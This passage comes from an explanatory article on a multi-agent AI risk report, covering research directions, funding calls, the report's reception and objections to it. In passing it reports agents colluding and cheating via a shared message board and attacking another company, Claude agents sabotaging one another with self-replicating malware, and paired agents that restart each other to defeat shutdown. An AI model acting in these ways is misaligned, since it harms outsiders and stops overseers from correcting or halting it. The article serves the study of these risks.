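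A newcomer could extend this by adding a fact-checking agent after each rewrite. The checker should compare each rewrite only with the version before it, because an agent far down a real chain may not have the original. If the checker removes most of the loss, the problem has an easy remedy. If it approves the same errors that the writers make, that would support the concern that similar models fail together.

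Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, because the experiment puts every article through eight rewrites and prevents the writers from going back to the source. It cannot show how many real articles pass through such chains, whether editors would catch the errors, or whether readers would be misled. Results for news stories also might not apply to agents that pass instructions to one another, where losing a single condition could matter more than losing ten details.

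### How to choose a problem

Before spending months on a problem, a newcomer can ask whether it would disappear if there were only one agent. The simplest check is to give one agent the whole task, with the same information and budget, as Khatua and colleagues did with their coding agents. In the rewriting project, a single model that rewrote its own text eight times would probably lose facts too, so the chain that uses one model throughout is close to a single-agent problem. The mixed chain and the fact-checker make the project a study of interaction.

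A newcomer could also ask whether a problem will be solved without their help. Companies have good reason to fix agents that misunderstand each other, because customers will notice. Hammond and colleagues expect private firms to develop communication protocols, which make agents more useful, but to invest too little in reporting incidents and monitoring. When it announced a joint funding call in 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation likewise wrote that it expects market forces to address only some of these problems. Companies are most likely to neglect problems that harm outsiders. Collusion between agents is the clearest example, since the firms that own the agents may profit from it.

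Predictions about which problems better models will solve are less reliable, as o3's poor cooperation in experiments by Yadav and colleagues showed. A newcomer can test this quickly by running the same experiment on an older and a newer model from one family. If the failure has almost disappeared in the newer model, another problem is probably a better use of time.

Some interesting questions are too expensive for a newcomer to study. Hammond and colleagues warn that experiments with many copies of a leading model are very expensive, and that it is hard to build test environments realistic enough for researchers to learn anything about the real world. Emergent agency is therefore a hard place to start, especially as the OpenAI incident involved about 1,200 agents. Small games are much easier to start with. Garcia Segura and colleagues did all their training on a single GPU, and an experiment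 that only prompts existing models doesn't need a GPU at all.

Collusion between two or three AI sellers does well by all these standards. It needs more than one agent, commercial incentives may make it worse, and a simulated market takes few resources to run. The rewriting project is a better first exercise because the code exists and the result is easy to measure, but more capable models may well solve much of the problem it studies.

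### Ways into the field in late 2026

People who are doing a PhD or about to start one can apply for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* until 20 December 2026. It offers budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, and access to other researchers in the field. In the previous round, the foundation also offered the top candidates a living stipend of up to $40,000 a year and accepted applicants from any region.

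Competition for the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowships is strong. The foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, about 6%, and applications had risen by 35% in a year, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. One new fellow will study the internal circuits that let agents coordinate covertly. Another will build a test environment with decoy agents designed to reveal collusion.

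Other programmes have run rounds that are now closed. The foundation's *Research Grants 2025* included a track for people early in their careers, and those interested in future grants can follow the newsletter listed on its page. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, had a cooperative AI track in 2025 for up to six people and sought applicants with expertise in cooperation and collective behaviour. A similar track would suit an economist or biologist who does not want to begin a PhD in machine learning.

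## How was the report received, and what are the objections to it?

The report's clearest effect so far has been on research funding. Researchers have also borrowed its classification, and several international reviews now treat multi-agent risk as a subject of its own, though the report's influence on them is harder to show. Published criticism is scarce.

### The joint funding call

On 11 June 2026, five organisations offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large populations of agents. They were Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's charitable arm), the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic funder of science) and ARIA (a British agency that funds research). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the terms of the call, lists the report as one of three works that inspired it.

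Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priority areas:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations
- the science of agent networks, including how groups gain new capabilities and why networks become volatile
- stress tests of the infrastructure that lets agents prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments
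- methods for monitoring agents already in use and limiting the harm they do collectively

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in the lower tier, or between $300,000 and $1 million in the upper one, for projects of one to two years. If every grant reached its maximum, the money would pay for ten large projects or 33 small ones. Companies could join a project but not lead it. One selection criterion, "philanthropic fit", is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. A way to detect collusion between rival firms' agents would probably meet this criterion, but a tool that helps one firm's agents share files probably would not, because the firm would pay for it.

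Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to announce awards in autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no awards as of 26 October, and the funders do not appear to have announced any by early December.

The call is not an independent endorsement of the report. The foundation published the report and helped launch the call, Hammond signed the foundation's announcement, and some of the report's authors worked at Google DeepMind. The backing of Schmidt Sciences and ARIA is better evidence that outsiders take the problem seriously. Even so, the call might have happened without the report, since the other two works that inspired it cover related topics.

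Google DeepMind's "Distributional AGI Safety" considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from a coordinated network of specialised systems, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. This possibility falls under emergent agency, the most speculative of the seven risk factors in Hammond et al., which focuses more on agents whose interests clash. ARIA's "Scaling Trust" programme thesis proposes infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without intermediaries, which is relevant to the report's problem of commitment and trust.

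### What researchers do with the classification

*Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion, cites the report, but a citation shows only that researchers know of it. Some papers also use its categories. Hagag and colleagues introduce their security experiments with the report's three failure modes and six of its seven risk factors, omitting only multi-agent security, the subject of their paper, though one of Hagag's co-authors, Anderson, works for the foundation.

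*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews safety tests for agents and puts multi-agent risks in a separate class. It cites the report's seven factors but describes the risks in its own terms: collusion, cascading failures, information leaks, emergent harmful behaviour and coordination failures. It does not list conflict separately.

There are also alternatives to the report. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, cites the report alongside a scheme by Bisconti and colleagues that sorts collective risks by scale, from micro to macro. It considers work by Idowu and colleagues closer to its own subject. Idowu and colleagues classify remedies instead of failures, drawing on existing human responses to collusion, such as punishing it, rewarding whistleblowers and redesigning markets.

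Even the funding call uses the report's terms loosely. It lists collusion, conflict, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency and security vulnerabilities as "failure modes", but the report classes the last three as risk factors. The call also leaves out miscoordination, perhaps because it focuses on agents with different owners.

### Reviews, risk databases and governments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al. 2026), backed by more than 30 countries, assesses general-purpose AI. According to an Australian report described below, it finds that interactions between agents introduce further risks. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Vincent Conitzer, who co-wrote the multi-agent report, also contributed to the international one. Neither this finding nor the shared contributors show that the international report adopted the multi-agent report's classification.

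The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database built from 74 earlier frameworks, offers stronger evidence. It lists "multi-agent risks" as one of 24 kinds of risk and defines them much as Hammond and colleagues do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al. 2026), 272 experts rated the 24 kinds anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. Multi-agent risks did not make the top five for severity, but the experts gave all 24 kinds at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. These figures are averages of the opinions of experts who had little data to go on.

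*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and describes practices for multi-agent systems as a subject of ongoing research. Multi-agent risk is therefore on an international agenda, but the overlap is weak evidence that Hammond et al. (2025) influenced it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al. 2026), written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is the most detailed government-funded work. It uses a different scheme, with three tiers based on who has the power to govern the agents. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations share a platform and agree on its rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority exists.

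Reid and colleagues' scheme addresses who can observe the agents, which the report's three failure modes leave open. If two sellers' agents started to fix prices, Hammond and colleagues would class this as collusion wherever it happened. Reid and colleagues would point out that the operator of a shared marketplace can watch the pattern of interactions between the agents, whereas the open internet has no such operator.

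In the Australian scheme, Reid and colleagues count collusion among the failures that have no equivalent within a single organisation. This seems too narrow, because one company ran all the agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The report's broader definition fits that case better.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also promoted the subject to policymakers. Its *New Memo* (2026) presents proposals from a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The proposals include standard IDs for agents and tests for conflict and collusion. The foundation's staff also wrote *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* for Tech Policy Press. Such work may spread the report's ideas, but it is not evidence that others have accepted them.

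### A quiet reception

The report drew little public debate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's launch post on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often discuss new work, had no comments by December 2025. *Multi-agent risks*, a long article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarises the report with almost no criticism.

So most of the objections below have no prominent advocate. They are based on the report's admissions, later evidence, or a comparison of the two.

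### Are conflict and collusion really failures?

The closest to a published critique is another paper with the main title *Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes a way to govern networks of agents. It adopts the report's three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) but argues that only miscoordination is a "proper failure", because it is the only one in which agents simply miss their objectives. Shared standards and better error handling can reduce it. On this view, conflict and collusion are the expected behaviour of agents that maximise their own utility, and safety training won't reliably prevent them.

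This is right about collusion, since sellers that collude have succeeded at the buyers' expense. It is only partly right about conflict. Two agents that both defect in the prisoner's dilemma have failed by their own standards, because each would have done better if both had cooperated.

Hammond and colleagues avoid the difficulty by judging cooperation by whether people want it, not by whether the agents are satisfied. The disagreement also makes little difference in practice, because if incentives cause the trouble, the natural remedy is to change them. The report recommends research on how to do that. In the contract experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models cooperated far more once they could make binding agreements, without any retraining.

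### Do the categories overlap too much?

The risk factors overlap, whereas the three failure modes are fairly distinct because they depend on two definite questions. The OpenAI incident could be filed under emergent agency, because the group did what a single agent probably could not, under selection pressures, because training may have taught the agents to defer to others, or under multi-agent security, because they attacked another company. Two careful people could sort the same incidents differently, so a count of incidents by risk factor would mean little.

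The best reply is that the seven factors work as a checklist of causes, and an event can have several. An investigator who considers all seven is less likely to stop at the first plausible explanation. This is a good reason to keep the list, but it doesn't justify using the list for statistics.

One anonymous expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues raised a related doubt, calling multi-agent risk more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of its own. This describes the risk factors well, but not price collusion, which harms buyers even if it triggers no other AI risk. The browser experiments by Hagag and colleagues also showed that a catalyst can still be worth testing separately.

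The report's breadth also limits its depth. It ranges from chaos theory to nuclear deterrence and can't go far into either. But it was meant to introduce people from many fields to the subject, and narrower works can supply the detail. Christian Schroeder de Witt's *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), for example, deals with just one of the seven risk factors.

### Small experiments on old models

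The report's new experiments are small, and several used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the report came out. Hammond and colleagues offer these experiments as illustrations, and later studies have found failures in much stronger models. For example, GPT-5 coding agents did worse in pairs than alone. The later work supports the claim that such failures happen, but it doesn't make the report's percentages valid estimates for current systems.

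Repeating the experiments with newer models would only partly solve the problem. Reid and colleagues point out that agents change their environment, so a test can become outdated even if the model stays the same. They imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of rivals. Six months later it may face dozens, competing for scarce slots with strategies that have adapted. Testers should therefore report how many other agents were present and what kind they were, as well as which model they tested.

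### Few agents meet strangers yet

Much of the report concerns agents that serve different principals, but the Cooperative AI Foundation concedes in its funding call that most present-day cases involve teams of agents run by a single principal.

Reid and colleagues found even less interaction when they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. As of mid-2026, these organisations had many agents but rarely designed them to work together. The exception was coding tools that split work among several agents. Customer-service systems often had only one agent active at a time, which passed the whole conversation to the next, so there was little room for misunderstanding. The consultation covered only a selection of firms, but it suggests that descriptions of millions of agents negotiating with one another did not match how firms were using them.

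There are two good replies. First, some of the failures can occur with a single principal. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents shared a codebase but had slightly different instructions, such as converting it to different programming languages. They often tried to stop one another, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. Second, simple pricing software with different owners already interacts in a real market, at German petrol stations.

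The second reply is about timing. Reid and colleagues expect shared infrastructure, such as emergency brakes that work across platforms, to be easier to build now than after many agents depend on other systems. This is plausible, but it applies to some research more than others. Identity systems need early agreement because everyone must use the same ones. A detailed study of how agents bargain might be more informative in a few years, when there are real cases to examine.

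### Should aligning single systems come first?

One objection is that many multi-agent failures might never start if each agent reliably did what it should. The OpenAI incident offers some support for this. According to Anderson, the agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so better alignment of each agent might have prevented much of what followed. Working as a group also does not always add much capability. Anthropic found that coordinated groups of agents discovered about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text.

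But good behaviour by each agent does not guarantee good behaviour by the group. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction or shutdown, without being corrigible as a group. In a simple illustration that is not theirs, two agents might share a task, each with instructions to start a replacement if the other stops. Each obeys at once when a person shuts it down, but someone who shuts them down one at a time will never end the task, because the remaining agent always starts another.

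Misuse raises a similar problem. The report describes a study in which single models produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts, while two models together did so in 43%. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and given them to separate Claude agents.

If developers were willing to wait, it would matter less whether researchers studied individual agents before groups. Hammond and colleagues do not necessarily advocate building advanced agents, but they expect others to build them. Companies already sell imperfectly aligned agents, so research on groups can't sensibly wait until research on individual agents is finished.

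### The missing benefits

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems. The firm Gilbert + Tobin picks out two of the brief exceptions: agents might inspect one another's workings and so coordinate better than people can, and delegating to agents might make it easier to represent many people's interests in collective decisions. It adds that some would see the second as social control.

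The report doesn't weigh benefits, and this omission matters most to someone choosing a safeguard. Banning private messages between agents would make some collusion harder, but it would also stop two delivery agents from agreeing on who takes which route, and the report gives little help in deciding whether the ban is worth that loss. However, a report about risks doesn't have to weigh benefits, and the foundation has covered them elsewhere, for example in its 2025 article on how AI could help people cooperate.
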